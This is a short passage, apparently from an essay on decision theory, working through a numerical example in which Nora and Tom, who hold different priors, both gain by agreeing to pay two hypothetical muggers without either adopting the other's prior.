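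Nora and Tom could still agree on what to do if each cared as much about the other's money as about their own. If both agree to pay both muggers, Nora also pays the mugger who rewards the complex worlds, and Tom also pays the one who rewards the simple world. By Nora's weights, her extra payment loses $75 and Tom's gains $100, for a net gain of $25. By Tom's weights, Nora's extra payment gains $700 and his loses $50, for a net gain of $650. Both gain from the agreement, and neither has to adopt the other's prior.
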